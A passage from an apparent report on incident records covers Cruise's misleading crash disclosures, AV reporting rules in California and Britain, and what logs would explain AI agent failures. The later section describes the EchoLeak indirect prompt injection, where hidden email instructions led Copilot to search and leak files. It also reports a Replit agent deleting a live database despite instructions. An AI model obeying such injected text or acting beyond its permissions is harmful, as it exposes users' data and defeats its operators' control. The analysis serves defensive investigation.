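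| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed | Later, from another agency |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | Nothing; the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered the video | By 19 October, when Cruise sent the video |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video, as many as six times, without interruption | During the meeting |

The city officials immediately asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath. Their question suggests the video was clear enough when it played properly, but relying on it was still a poor way to disclose the most important fact. Notes from Cruise's preparation for the NHTSA meeting call the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". When the video failed, nobody from Cruise mentioned the movement.

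Cruise could reconstruct the crash to within hundredths of a second, but it couldn't establish which video it had shown the DMV at a presentation the next day. The DMV says the video ended at the first stop. Most of the Cruise staff who attended say they played the full version, though one agreed with the DMV. A forensic examination of the presenter's computer confirmed that he had the full video and had shared his screen for over 20 minutes, but it couldn't show which video he had played.

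Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which supports this finding. But colleagues gave second-hand accounts of staff who felt they had "dodged a bullet" when the DMV didn't notice the dragging. The law firm was also working for Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed no regulators. Its finding is best read as a failure to prove intent, and it does not excuse the false statement to the press.

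### What the written reports left out

NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO) requires named vehicle makers, equipment makers and operators to report certain crashes. For an ADS, the order in force in 2023 covered crashes that caused injury or property damage if the system had been in use within the previous 30 seconds. For Level 2 systems, the same 30-second rule applies, and the crash must involve at least one of the following:

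- a death;
- a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag deployment;
- a vehicle that needs towing;
- someone taken to hospital.

NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the 2024 settlement with Cruise, sets out the reporting deadlines that applied to this crash. A company had to report a crash within one day of learning of it and update the report on the tenth day. If it later received important new information, it had to update the report again by the middle of the following month.

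The report is a form with separate fields and a narrative. Exponent took the time of the crash, the speed limit, the car's mileage and its hardware and software versions from Cruise's report. Such fields are easy to compare between crashes. But an unusual event such as the dragging belongs in the narrative, which is meant to cover "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

The Cruise paralegal who drafted the one-day report did not know about the dragging. His supervisors changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding the car's second movement. Some staff later said they had thought the form covered only the collision, which is hard to reconcile with the words "post-crash".

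For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news of the incident, and of the pedestrian in particular. One answered "unfortunately no", referring to the pedestrian's medical condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and filed a report saying "no updates". Cruise's procedures did not require anyone to review a report that contained no changes. The dragging first appeared in an update on 3 November, after General Motors pressed for its inclusion. One of Cruise's lawyers had thought this unnecessary because a separate recall report would cover the dragging.

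Cruise had known about the dragging for hours when it filed the first report, so the short deadline was not the problem. NHTSA has since relaxed the deadlines. According to the NTSB, makers used to have one day to report a Level 2 crash that involved a death, a vulnerable road user or a trip to hospital, and five days for the others. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 gives them five days for all of these crashes. The extra time may produce fuller first reports, but it also means NHTSA hears of the worst crashes later. It would not have helped with Cruise's ten-day report, which was still wrong after more than a week.

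### The recall and the penalties

Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked on 3 October whether the company should take its driverless cars off the road until it had a quick software fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided against it, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The cars kept running until the DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, citing the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. Cruise then paused its driverless service everywhere.

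On 2 November Cruise filed a recall covering 950 of its driving systems. The recall report identified the defect as the system's misclassification of the impact as a side collision. Cruise said that new software would have kept the car stationary in this crash, and promised to install it before driverless service resumed. The fix depended on the car's log of its internal state, since speed and braking data would not have shown that the system had misplaced the impact. The defect description does not mention the map error or the failure to anticipate the first collision, both of which Exponent listed as contributing factors in December.

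Under the consent order of September 2024, Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million. The order also required it to submit a plan for better reporting and, every 90 days, information on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations. NHTSA says it discovered the omissions by watching the video it had requested. A regulator with only the form would have had no reason to suspect them. Cruise also added missing details to four earlier reports on low-speed crashes.

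Cruise offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000 to settle a case over its disclosures. The commercial damage was far greater. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating at the time.

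### Why report counts mislead

Cruise's remote staff knew of the crash within moments. The maker of a privately owned car may never hear that one of its cars has crashed, and the SGO's deadline starts only when the maker learns of the crash. A maker that is good at detecting crashes will therefore file more reports than one that is not, even if their cars are equally safe.

The NTSB's 2026 review of Level 2 reports shows how large this effect may be. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total. Nine makers filed fewer than ten each, and eight filed between 10 and 31. Telematics was the source of about 74% of all reports, and Tesla accounted for 95% of those. These percentages imply roughly the following numbers:

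| | All reports | From telematics | From other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 2,439 | 2,020 | 420 |
| All other makers | 430 | 105 | 325 |

Without the telematics reports, Tesla's share would fall from 85% to about 56%. This correction is rough because Tesla would have learned of some of those crashes in other ways. The remaining difference could come from more cars, more use of the system or a higher crash rate. The counts are not enough to separate these explanations because the SGO does not require makers to report the miles driven with Level 2 systems on.

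Level 2 systems are also common outside Tesla. A study by NHTSA and nine other makers or groups, whose brands account for 80% of American passenger vehicles, found lane centring in 54% of their 2023 models. The NTSB concludes that Level 2 crashes are probably underreported.

Ford filed 35 reports in the same period. Sixteen came from drivers or their representatives, and the source of another 11 is unclear from the database. Only two list telematics as the source. One of those concerned a test of a developmental system, and in the other, according to the description, the driver had told Ford about the crash. Ford did not design its telematics programs to find reportable crashes, and they do not transmit whether an airbag has deployed.

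Ford learned of the fatal San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators asked it for details. Without the forum post and the NTSB's request, both crashes might have stayed out of the database.

In April 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their makers of reportable crashes. The Philadelphia car already had much of the capability needed. It called 911 through the driver's phone after the crash, and Ford received some crash data, but the data did not show whether BlueCruise was on. If they had, Ford could have recognised the crash as one it might have to report.

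## How tests and data collection are documented in California and Britain

Cruise had to report its crash to NHTSA under the Standing General Order. Far more often, a test vehicle's software has difficulty and a person takes over before a crash. From 2014, California required companies testing automated vehicles to report such takeovers, called disengagements, to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) once a year.

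### What a disengagement report contained

Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement was a deactivation of the automation for one of two reasons: the technology had failed, or safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Together with the DMV's form, *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2021), the rule required these fields for each event:

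- the date and the vehicle's identification number;
- whether the vehicle could operate without a driver, and whether it had one at the time;
- who or what ended automated driving: the software, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger;
- the type of road;
- a plain-language description of the cause.

Companies also reported how many automated miles each vehicle drove each month. They did not have to give the time of day, the speed, the exact location or the software version.

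The description of the cause could be accurate but uninformative. If a test car drifted towards a cyclist and the driver grabbed the wheel, one company might write "precautionary takeover near cyclist" and another "planned path too close to cyclist". The first suggests a careful driver and the second a software fault, but neither shows whether the car had detected the cyclist.

In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its automation shutting down. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a diagnostic function could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's position. Recording the cause as "positioning error" would have seemed adequate, but it would have sent engineers looking for a fault in the positioning system.

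Companies could also disagree about which takeovers counted, since they had to judge whether safety required one. Suppose two companies with equally good cars each drove 10,000 miles and had 40 takeovers, four of them necessary for safety. If one company reported all 40 and the other reported only the four, the first would have a disengagement every 250 miles and the second would have one every 2,500 miles. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for replacing the old rule, the DMV writes that companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, which is much broader than the rule's own definition.

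The DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The campaign group Consumer Watchdog compared them anyway. It found that Nuro, which is developing a robotaxi with Uber and Lucid, had 244 disengagements in 2025, up from 103 in 2024. Nuro drove 157,561 miles in 2025, so it had one disengagement every

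157,561 / 244 ≈ 646 miles.

Waymo drove about 21 times as far and Zoox about eight times as far, and both improved their rates. Nuro's increase could mean that it drove more, chose harder routes, told its drivers to intervene sooner or released worse software. Readers can check the first explanation against the mileage figures, but they can't use the other fields to tell the remaining three apart.

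The disengagement reports also left out commercial service. The Assembly's paper says Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, so the reports probably missed most of its driving.

### California's new reports

California dropped disengagement reports in new regulations that took effect on 28 April 2026. The DMV's memo *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the dates for their replacements. Companies had to use the new collision reports immediately, monthly test reports began on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports on commercial service were due by 30 September. All of these duties are now in force. The regulations, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, require the following from companies that test:

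| Report | Who files it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Testers with a safety driver | Date, time, coordinates, cause |
| Immobilisations | Testers without a driver | Date, time, coordinates, vehicle, minutes stopped, how it was moved, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle |
| Hard braking | Both | Date, time, coordinates, vehicle, object perceived, its distance and closing speed, strength of braking |
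| Miles driven | Both | Automated miles for each vehicle |
| Collisions | Both | The contents of the federal crash report |

Hard braking has the clearest definition. A company must report an event if the automation slows the car by at least 3 m/s, with a deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Two companies that apply these numbers should count the same events. The company must also report the type of object that made the car brake, which records part of the software's internal state. One permitted answer is "no recognized object". This answer is important because a car that brakes hard for nothing is liable to be hit from behind. The Assembly's paper cites a study in *Accident Analysis & Prevention* which found that 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions.

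However, the speed limit in the definition excludes many city streets. The driverless taxi in an earlier example, which stopped just short of a cyclist, braked at 7 m/s² and slowed by 11.1 m/s, well above both thresholds. Its maker would not have to report the event if it happened on a 25 mph street. Companies in commercial service would not have to report it at all, because only testers file braking reports.

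The new definition of a system failure may also exclude events that the old one covered. It refers to a malfunction that prevents the automation from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies had argued for this measure to avoid reporting routine takeovers, and the DMV agreed that disengagements had provided little insight into safety. If the operator in Tempe had been watching and had braked in time, Uber would have had to report the takeover under the old rule because safety required it. Uber could argue under the new definition that nothing had malfunctioned, since the software was predicting paths as designed. Another company might report the same event, because the definition includes "degraded" performance.

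A useful clause also requires companies to report every takeover that follows a system failure, regardless of what a later simulation predicts would have happened without the takeover.

Routine system-failure reports don't include the vehicle's identification number or software version. If a company reports ten failures in a month, the DMV can't tell from the reports whether the failures began with a software update or all came from one car with a loose cable. The DMV can request the software version and up to 30 seconds of sensor data, but it must first notice a reason to ask.

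The regulations also require test vehicles to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in a read-only format, and companies must keep it for three years. UN Regulation 185 requires only seven seconds of images before a trigger. But California sets no minimum for how long recording must continue after a collision, which is when the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian.

### Planning for an investigation in Britain

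Companies can test automated vehicles in Britain without a permit. According to the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023), they need insurance, a roadworthy vehicle and a driver or operator, in the vehicle or elsewhere, who is ready to take control. The code is guidance, but failing to follow it can affect a company's liability in court. The department's page *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019) records an update on 24 June 2026 that simplified the requirements for safety drivers and made the terminology more consistent.

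Under the 2023 text, companies should document the software versions on every test vehicle. The text also strongly recommends that they plan how police will get incident data "readily and immediately", without damaging its value as evidence and in a form that can be understood without complex analysis. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Driverless cars code strengthened*, lists some of the data that recorders should capture under the code: the software and hardware under test, whether the vehicle is in manual or automated mode, its speed and location, and how close other vehicles and objects are.

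A separate specification, PAS 1882, deals with managing this data. Britain's standards body published it in March 2021 and offers it free of charge. BSI's *New standard to promote good data management practices in automated vehicle trials* (2021) calls it the first consensus standard on trial data for incident investigation. Its scope, set out in *Data collection and management for automated vehicle trials*, is the collection, curation, storage and sharing of information from trials on any land with public access. A company that wants to meet requirements of this kind has to settle a number of practical matters before its first trip:

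| Task | What to settle in advance |
|---|---|
| Collection | The data elements, the sampling rate of each, and the clock that every device follows |
| Curation | Who copies the data, who checks that it is complete, and how to log everyone who handles it |
| Storage | Where the originals stay, for how long, and what stops the system from overwriting them |
| Sharing | Who may have the data, who answers requests at night, how fast, and in what format |

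It is hard to make good decisions after a crash about how to retrieve data and when to notify people that it is ready. When a Tesla technician tried to read the Key Largo car's data at a service centre, there was no agreed way to do so without risking the original data. At Cruise, the full video was ready four hours before the system notified anyone.

PAS 1882 covers the data a vehicle needs for driving, as well as information that the company receives, generates or holds for other purposes. In Tempe, the second category would have included the video that showed the operator looking down and the log from the car's tablet, which contradicted her statement that she had been using the tablet.

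#### After the trial

Makers keep updating vehicles in service, so a successful trial becomes weaker evidence about the software on the road. TRL's minimum dataset specification of 2022, written for the British government, covers monitoring vehicles in use, in particular those that travel at no more than 20 mph. It recommends both lagging and leading measures. Lagging measures, such as collisions, are accurate signs of danger but rare. Leading measures, such as a short time to collision, uncertain object detection or a broken traffic rule, are common enough to reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt, but they include many harmless events.

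For collisions, TRL proposes saving data when acceleration reaches 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²). It calculates that the forward trigger in SAE's data logger standard is equivalent to about 1.13 g and could miss some serious collisions. The lower threshold would have saved data from the taxi's near miss, because braking at 7 m/s² is about 0.7 g. It would also save data when a delivery robot hit a parked car at 5 km/h and stopped within a quarter of a second. TRL advises checking the threshold against each vehicle's normal driving, since ordinary hard braking could otherwise trigger recording repeatedly. It also proposes triggers for contact with pedestrians and cyclists and for any manoeuvre in which the vehicle abandons its trip and comes to a safe stop.

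Police, regulators and safety investigators may need the same data for different purposes. Arnold and Perren distinguish the police, who look for offences by people, from a regulator that checks whether the vehicle performs as its maker promised. They also proposed an independent body that would investigate without assigning blame and would at first examine every collision involving automation of Level 3 or above. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes up this idea by providing for inspectors whose job is to identify ways to reduce the risk of harm rather than to establish fault. A police officer may only need to know that the software was driving, but an inspector also has to know which version it was and whether its maker had tested it in similar conditions.

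### A worked test record

Take the delivery robot that dented a parked car. Its operator has written new planning software that should leave more room, and tests it on a closed street. The robot has to pass a parked car 20 times, and on some passes an assistant opens a door in front of it. The record below is invented:

| Entry | Content | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Perception 4.2.1; planner 3.8.0, new; map of 2 March | Did anyone test the version that later failed? |
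| Hardware | Robot 7; front camera replaced on 5 March | Could a new part explain the result? |
| Configuration | Minimum clearance 0.6 m; robots in service use 0.4 m | Did the test use the same settings as the street? |
| Conditions | Dry, overcast, 9 °C, no other traffic | Does the result apply to rain or low sun? |
| Scenario | 20 passes; door opens on 5, with the robot 3 m away; any contact is a failure | What did "passed" mean before the test began? |
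| Sensor calibration | Lidar read 5.02 m to a target at 5.00 m; camera not calibrated since replacement | Were the measurements right? |
| Operator actions | Stopped the robot on pass 12 for a dog, and at 14:33:40 on pass 16 because it looked too close to the door | Did the software or a person prevent contact? |
| Known data gaps | No camera images from 14:33:35 to 14:33:52, because the memory card was slow | Does a lack of images mean that nothing happened? |
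| Exclusions | Pass 12; the test leader decided this before seeing the data | Did the company leave out bad results? |
| Changes to logging | From pass 9, the log includes objects with confidence above 0.3; previously 0.5 | Did detection improve, or only the recording of it? |

Without these details, the operator might summarise the day as "20 passes, no contact". Excluding pass 12 leaves 19, and a person stopped the robot on one of those. So the software completed 18 passes on its own, all with a clearance setting that robots in service don't use. The test doesn't support releasing the new planner at 0.4 metres.

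The images are missing for the five seconds before the operator stopped the robot on pass 16, the most interesting part of the test. Engineers can still use the lidar data to see how close the robot was to the door, but they should be careful with any detection that depended on the new camera, because nobody had calibrated it.

The change to logging is the easiest entry to forget. Suppose the log averages 14 objects per pass before the change and 23 after it. An engineer who finds the files a year later could conclude that the robot had become much better at detecting objects, when the recorder had only begun to include weaker detections.

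The measured calibration values matter for the same reason as in the Lion Air case, where an engineer reported a satisfactory sensor test but did not write down the readings. A reader can check a recorded value of 5.02 metres, but would have to trust the technician if the entry said only "Lidar calibrated". Some other entries have precedents in law. TRL describes German legislation of 2021 that requires keepers of automated vehicles to store software status, weather conditions and the delay and capacity of the network connection, among other data. Network delay and capacity would also belong in the robot's record if a remote operator had to stop it over a mobile network.

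A California disengagement report on pass 16 would have contained the date, the robot's number, the type of road, the takeover by a remote operator and a line such as "too close to obstacle". It would have answered one of the ten questions in the table.

### From test runs to datasets

Companies often reuse test recordings to train or check new software. The engineers who reuse them may not know how their colleagues collected the data. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first released in 2018, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that a dataset should come with a document like the datasheet for an electronic component. The document explains why the dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and what it is suitable for. The questions on collection cover which instruments or procedures they used and how they validated them, how they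 chose a sample, who did the work, and over what period. Other questions cover missing information and known errors.

For example, the robot's operator might pool 400 runs and discard 60 because rain had blurred the camera. A datasheet would show that the dataset contained hardly any rain, but the remaining 340 test records would not, even if each were perfect. If a robot trained on that data later hit something in a downpour, the datasheet would give investigators an obvious explanation to test. They would still need the individual test records to learn, say, which of the 340 runs used an uncalibrated camera.

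### The burden on small developers

Under California's old rule, a company with a quiet year filed one disengagement report. A company that tests with a safety driver now files monthly reports on collisions, braking, mileage and system failures, which comes to

4 × 12 = 48

reports a year. It must file even when there is nothing to report. In the 2023–24 reporting period, 20 permit holders did no testing on public roads at all, according to the DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*. A company in that position would now send the state up to 48 reports a year to say that nothing happened. Companies that run robotaxi services also have separate duties to the state's utilities commission, which the legal blog Inside Global Tech notes are unchanged.

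Filling in the worked test record also takes time. Software can enter the versions, settings and clock readings, but a person has to describe the scenario, the exclusions and the reasons for stepping in. If that takes ten minutes a run, a team making five runs a day, 220 days a year, would spend about 183 hours a year on it, which is more than a month of one engineer's time. That would be a noticeable burden for a team of five, though a very small one for a large company.

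These costs are still small compared with the cost of testing. California now requires 50,000 miles with a safety driver before a company may test light vehicles without one, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Two cars that each cover 100 miles a day would need 250 days to reach that total. If a company can't say which software drove those miles, it may have to repeat some of them.

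Small developers can also benefit from other companies' records. Goedicke and colleagues argue that a dangerous road situation threatens any test vehicle that meets it, so companies that withhold this information make their competitors' tests riskier. They also point out that passers-by can't individually consent to being part of a test, and see data sharing as part of what companies owe the public in return. A small company's car can injure someone as badly as a large company's, which is a reason to base the requirements on how much a company tests rather than on its size. California could replace the monthly reports from inactive companies with a single notice when testing resumes, without losing data. It could also add the software version to its system-failure report, which would place almost no burden on companies because their vehicles can fill it in automatically.

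## What records would explain the EchoLeak attack on an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by searching a mailbox, running code or making a purchase. Code around the model, called scaffolding, assembles the text the model receives and passes its requests to the tools. An agent's failure may leave no physical evidence, such as the dent or skid mark that a car or delivery robot usually leaves when it fails. If an agent sends a confidential file to a stranger, almost all the evidence is whatever the computers involved happened to store.

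Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs and can draw on a user's emails and files. In June 2025 the security startup Aim Security publicly disclosed EchoLeak, its name for a flaw in Copilot. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that an attacker only had to send the user a harmless-looking email containing hidden instructions for Copilot. When Copilot processed the email, it could follow the instructions to search internal files for sensitive data and reveal what it found, without the user clicking on anything.

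Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection because the attacker's instructions reach the model through material it processes for someone else. Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim, blames a basic design flaw in agents, which handle trusted and untrusted text in the same "thought process".

### What the public record contains

Aim discovered the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, found further problems in May and had fixed the flaw by the time Aim published it on 11 June. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected.

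The official vulnerability record, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, describes the flaw in one sentence as "command injection" in Copilot that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The field for the affected version contains only a dash. This matters little to customers, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and they have no patch to install. But an investigator would want to know which version was running before April, which one had the incomplete fix, and what changed after that.

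The record also contains two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The scores differ partly because only Microsoft's accounts for an attacker tampering with some data as well as reading it.

Published accounts differ on when Copilot processed the email. Gruss told Fortune that Copilot scans a user's emails in the background. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) write in *The Agent Incident Registry* that Copilot retrieved the email during an interaction that the user had started. Gruss's account would mean that every mailbox that received such an email was at risk, while Kumar and colleagues' account would limit the risk to users who then asked Copilot something that made it retrieve the email. Two time stamps from an activity log, one for the user's request and one for the retrieval, would show which account is correct.

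Microsoft may well be right that no customers were affected, and the vulnerability record lists no known exploitation. But neither Microsoft's statement nor the record explains how anyone checked. Victims probably wouldn't have reported an attack because, according to Gruss, Copilot also hid from the user where the instructions came from. The check must therefore have relied on Microsoft's own logs, and outsiders don't know what those contained or how far back they went.

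### EchoLeak among 487 records

Public evidence about incidents involving AI agents is usually thin. Kumar and colleagues collected 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. They classify harm as realised if it happened and as demonstrated if someone only showed that it was possible. In July 2025 a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to make changes, so that record counts as realised. EchoLeak counts as demonstrated because nobody has documented a harmed customer.

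In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of those (24%) involved realised harm. This does not mean that agents cause harm 24% of the time. Nobody knows how many agent runs ended without incident, and the share depends heavily on how events become public, as the figures for the full registry show:

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
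| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Researcher or company disclosed a flaw | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The share of records with realised harm would fall if companies paid more researchers to look for flaws, even if no agent became safer. The share also depends on a few prolific sources, and excluding the ten largest raises it from 24% to 40% among the 336 records.

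Kumar and colleagues wanted their registry to record whether safeguards had worked, what privileges the agent's tools had and how much money the victims lost. They left all three out of their analysis because too few public sources covered them. An engineer trying to prevent a repeat would most want to know about the safeguards and privileges.

### Three kinds of cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for deciding which records to collect. The framework borrows from accident investigation in aviation and other fields, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. It divides the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

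System factors are properties an agent keeps from one task to the next: its training data and feedback, its training methods, its scaffolding, and its system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

Contextual factors come from the agent's particular task, its tools and the information it encounters. A customer service agent might give generic advice only because its access to the order database is temporarily limited. A malicious email is also a contextual factor.

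Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent handles the task. The framework divides them into observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant adding payments to a website. It might overlook existing code (observation) or not understand that subscriptions need repeated billing (understanding). It might build its own form for card details when a safer one is available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action execution). These labels describe behaviour and don't imply that the model thinks as a person does.

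Each group calls for different evidence:

| Record | Causes it can test |
|---|---|
| Activity log: system prompt, entries from the scaffolding | System |
| Activity log: user's prompts, emails, web pages and other outside information | Contextual |
| Activity log: written reasoning, answers and actions, time stamps and identifiers | All three |
| System documentation, change logs and code | System |
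| Exact configuration and access to the model | All three, mainly by reconstructing the incident |
| Tool information: versions, permissions, stored data, errors | Contextual |

An activity log in this sense covers the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and any second model that checks the first. The model's output alone often doesn't show what happened, because a filter may have removed part of it before the user saw it.

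One entry in Ezell and colleagues' framework seems too narrow because it links outside information only to contextual factors. Investigators also need this information to identify cognitive errors. For example, they can't show that a model misread an email unless they have the email.

### Applying the framework to EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues use public information to find causes of all three kinds. Copilot's scaffolding caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. The attacker had placed instructions in an inbox that Copilot could access. The cognitive error is harder to establish, because the model may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user or recognized it as malicious and followed it anyway.

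To learn more, they would want the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and outputs, and the documentation and change logs for Copilot's defences against prompt injection. The following table extends their analysis to show why each record would be useful:

| Possible failure | Record that would reveal it | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| The input filter never examined the email | Scaffolding log for that email | Send all outside text through the filter |
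| The filter examined the email and let it through | The filter's score, threshold and version | Improve the filter |
| Copilot had access to more files than the task needed | Tool permissions, list of files retrieved | Narrow its access |
| The model mistook the hidden text for the user's request | The model's full input, with the source of each part | Separate instructions from data more clearly |
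| The model identified the text as malicious and complied | Reasoning and repeated test runs | Change the training |
| The output check let confidential data through | The output, its destination and the result of the check | Block such destinations |

Several of these failures could have happened together. Gruss says Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points along the chain, so a successful attack had to get past all of them. A summary such as "prompt injection, now fixed" would fit any row. It would also fit a repair that blocked only the wording Aim had used and left the underlying weakness in place. Because Microsoft has not published the design of the scaffolding, outsiders can't tell which failures it repaired.

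The conversation on the user's screen would have been a poor substitute for the activity log because it shows the user's question and Copilot's answer, but not necessarily the hidden instructions, the other files Copilot retrieved or the filter's result.

### What to report and what to keep

A complete log of a successful EchoLeak attack would contain the stolen data and working instructions for stealing more, so publishing it would leak the data again. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what belongs in an incident report from what the company should keep in case investigators ask for it.

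A report should contain the exact version of the model and of the system around it, links to public documentation, and a redacted activity log or its harmless parts. It should also list the agent's tools, their versions, the actions they allowed and the information they could access. Where it is safe, the report should include settings such as the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Without these settings, a second run on the same input may produce a different result. EchoLeak's public record meets few of these requirements and lacks a version number, which could have been published without revealing anything sensitive.

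The company should keep the full inputs and outputs of every component, with timestamps and anonymised identifiers for users and sessions. It should also keep details of training, a change log for each version, and the state of each tool before, during and after the incident. For a shopping agent, the tool state might be the contents of the basket. In serious cases, investigators may need to work with the model itself, on the company's premises or through a special connection.

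How long should a company keep all this? When Ezell and colleagues wrote in May 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs from its models for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Suppose an attacker had used a flaw like EchoLeak on 1 February 2025 and an investigator began looking when Aim published its findings on 11 June, 130 days later. With a 30-day limit, the company would have deleted the evidence

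130 − 30 = 100 days

earlier. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that the company extends if an incident needs investigation. In EchoLeak's case, Aim's report in January could have served as the trigger. If Microsoft had suspended deletion then, it could have searched all of the logs from that point on, plus whatever it still held from before.

OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers zero-retention contracts, under which the company by default stores none of the customer's data unless the law requires it. Customers with the most sensitive data have the most reason to want such a contract, but a leak from one of them could do the most damage, and the AI company would have no log of it. Ezell and colleagues suggest strict conditions for granting these contracts and want longer storage where agents handle purchases, financial decisions or weapon-related content. A customer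 with a zero-retention contract could keep its own log, but it might not have access to the model's reasoning or the scaffolding's log entries.

Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping an AI office assistant's logs than to recording whether a car's cruise control was on. The assistant's logs can contain medical letters, salaries and unsent drafts, and a company that keeps them for two years creates an attractive target for thieves. That is a good reason for encryption, restricted access and a fixed deletion date, but a weaker reason to discard the parts with little private content, such as versions, permissions and filter results.

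### Finding the decisive step

A complete log helps only if someone can find the error in it. Researchers have tested whether AI models can find errors in the logs of systems where several agents divide up a task, such as one browsing the web, another planning and a third writing code.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the first large test, Who&When, from 184 failures in 127 such systems. For each failure, three experts identified the responsible agent and the decisive step. A step is decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. If there are several, the earliest counts:

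t* = min { t : the run failed, but would succeed with step t corrected }.

In one case from Who&When, a system has to count the films that two rankings share. A web agent retrieves a correct table at step 12. At step 16 an assistant compares the rankings and overlooks the film *Demon Slayer*, so the system answers five instead of six at step 19. The decisive error is therefore at step 16, although the wrong number appears at step 19.

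The experts needed 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The AI models did much worse. They were best at finding the responsible agent when shown the whole log at once, with an accuracy of 53.5%, and best at finding the decisive step when going through the log step by step, with an accuracy of 14.2%. When shown the whole log, they found the decisive step in under 9% of cases on average, which is worse than random guessing. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy was close to zero.

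#### The cost of missing inputs

Some of those failures came from the logs themselves. Who&When contains what the agents wrote but not everything they had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from such logs. They collected 220 new failures from three systems and recorded each agent's full input, its output, its tool calls and the configuration of the whole system. Then they removed parts of the record and measured the effect:

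| Record available to the AI model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Without system information | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

An output log shows the order of events but not what information each agent had when it acted. If an agent used the wrong price in a calculation, its output alone can't show whether it misread the price or received the wrong one. For EchoLeak, a log without inputs would leave out the email that carried the attack.

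Chen and colleagues also let the model re-run the system from a suspected step with a changed input. This raised its accuracy in identifying the step from 30.3% to 33.3%, a smaller gain than recording the inputs gave. In these tests, they gave the model the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, accuracy on the full record fell to 26.1%.

Chen and colleagues define the decisive step differently from Zhang and colleagues. If a later component was supposed to catch an error and didn't, Chen and colleagues blame that component. In EchoLeak, the earliest decisive error, which Zhang and colleagues look for, might be the input filter letting the email through. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, responsibility could move to the output check. Two companies could therefore report different causes from identical logs, and both could be right by their own definition, so a report should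 state which definition it uses.

#### Newer results, and a warning about them

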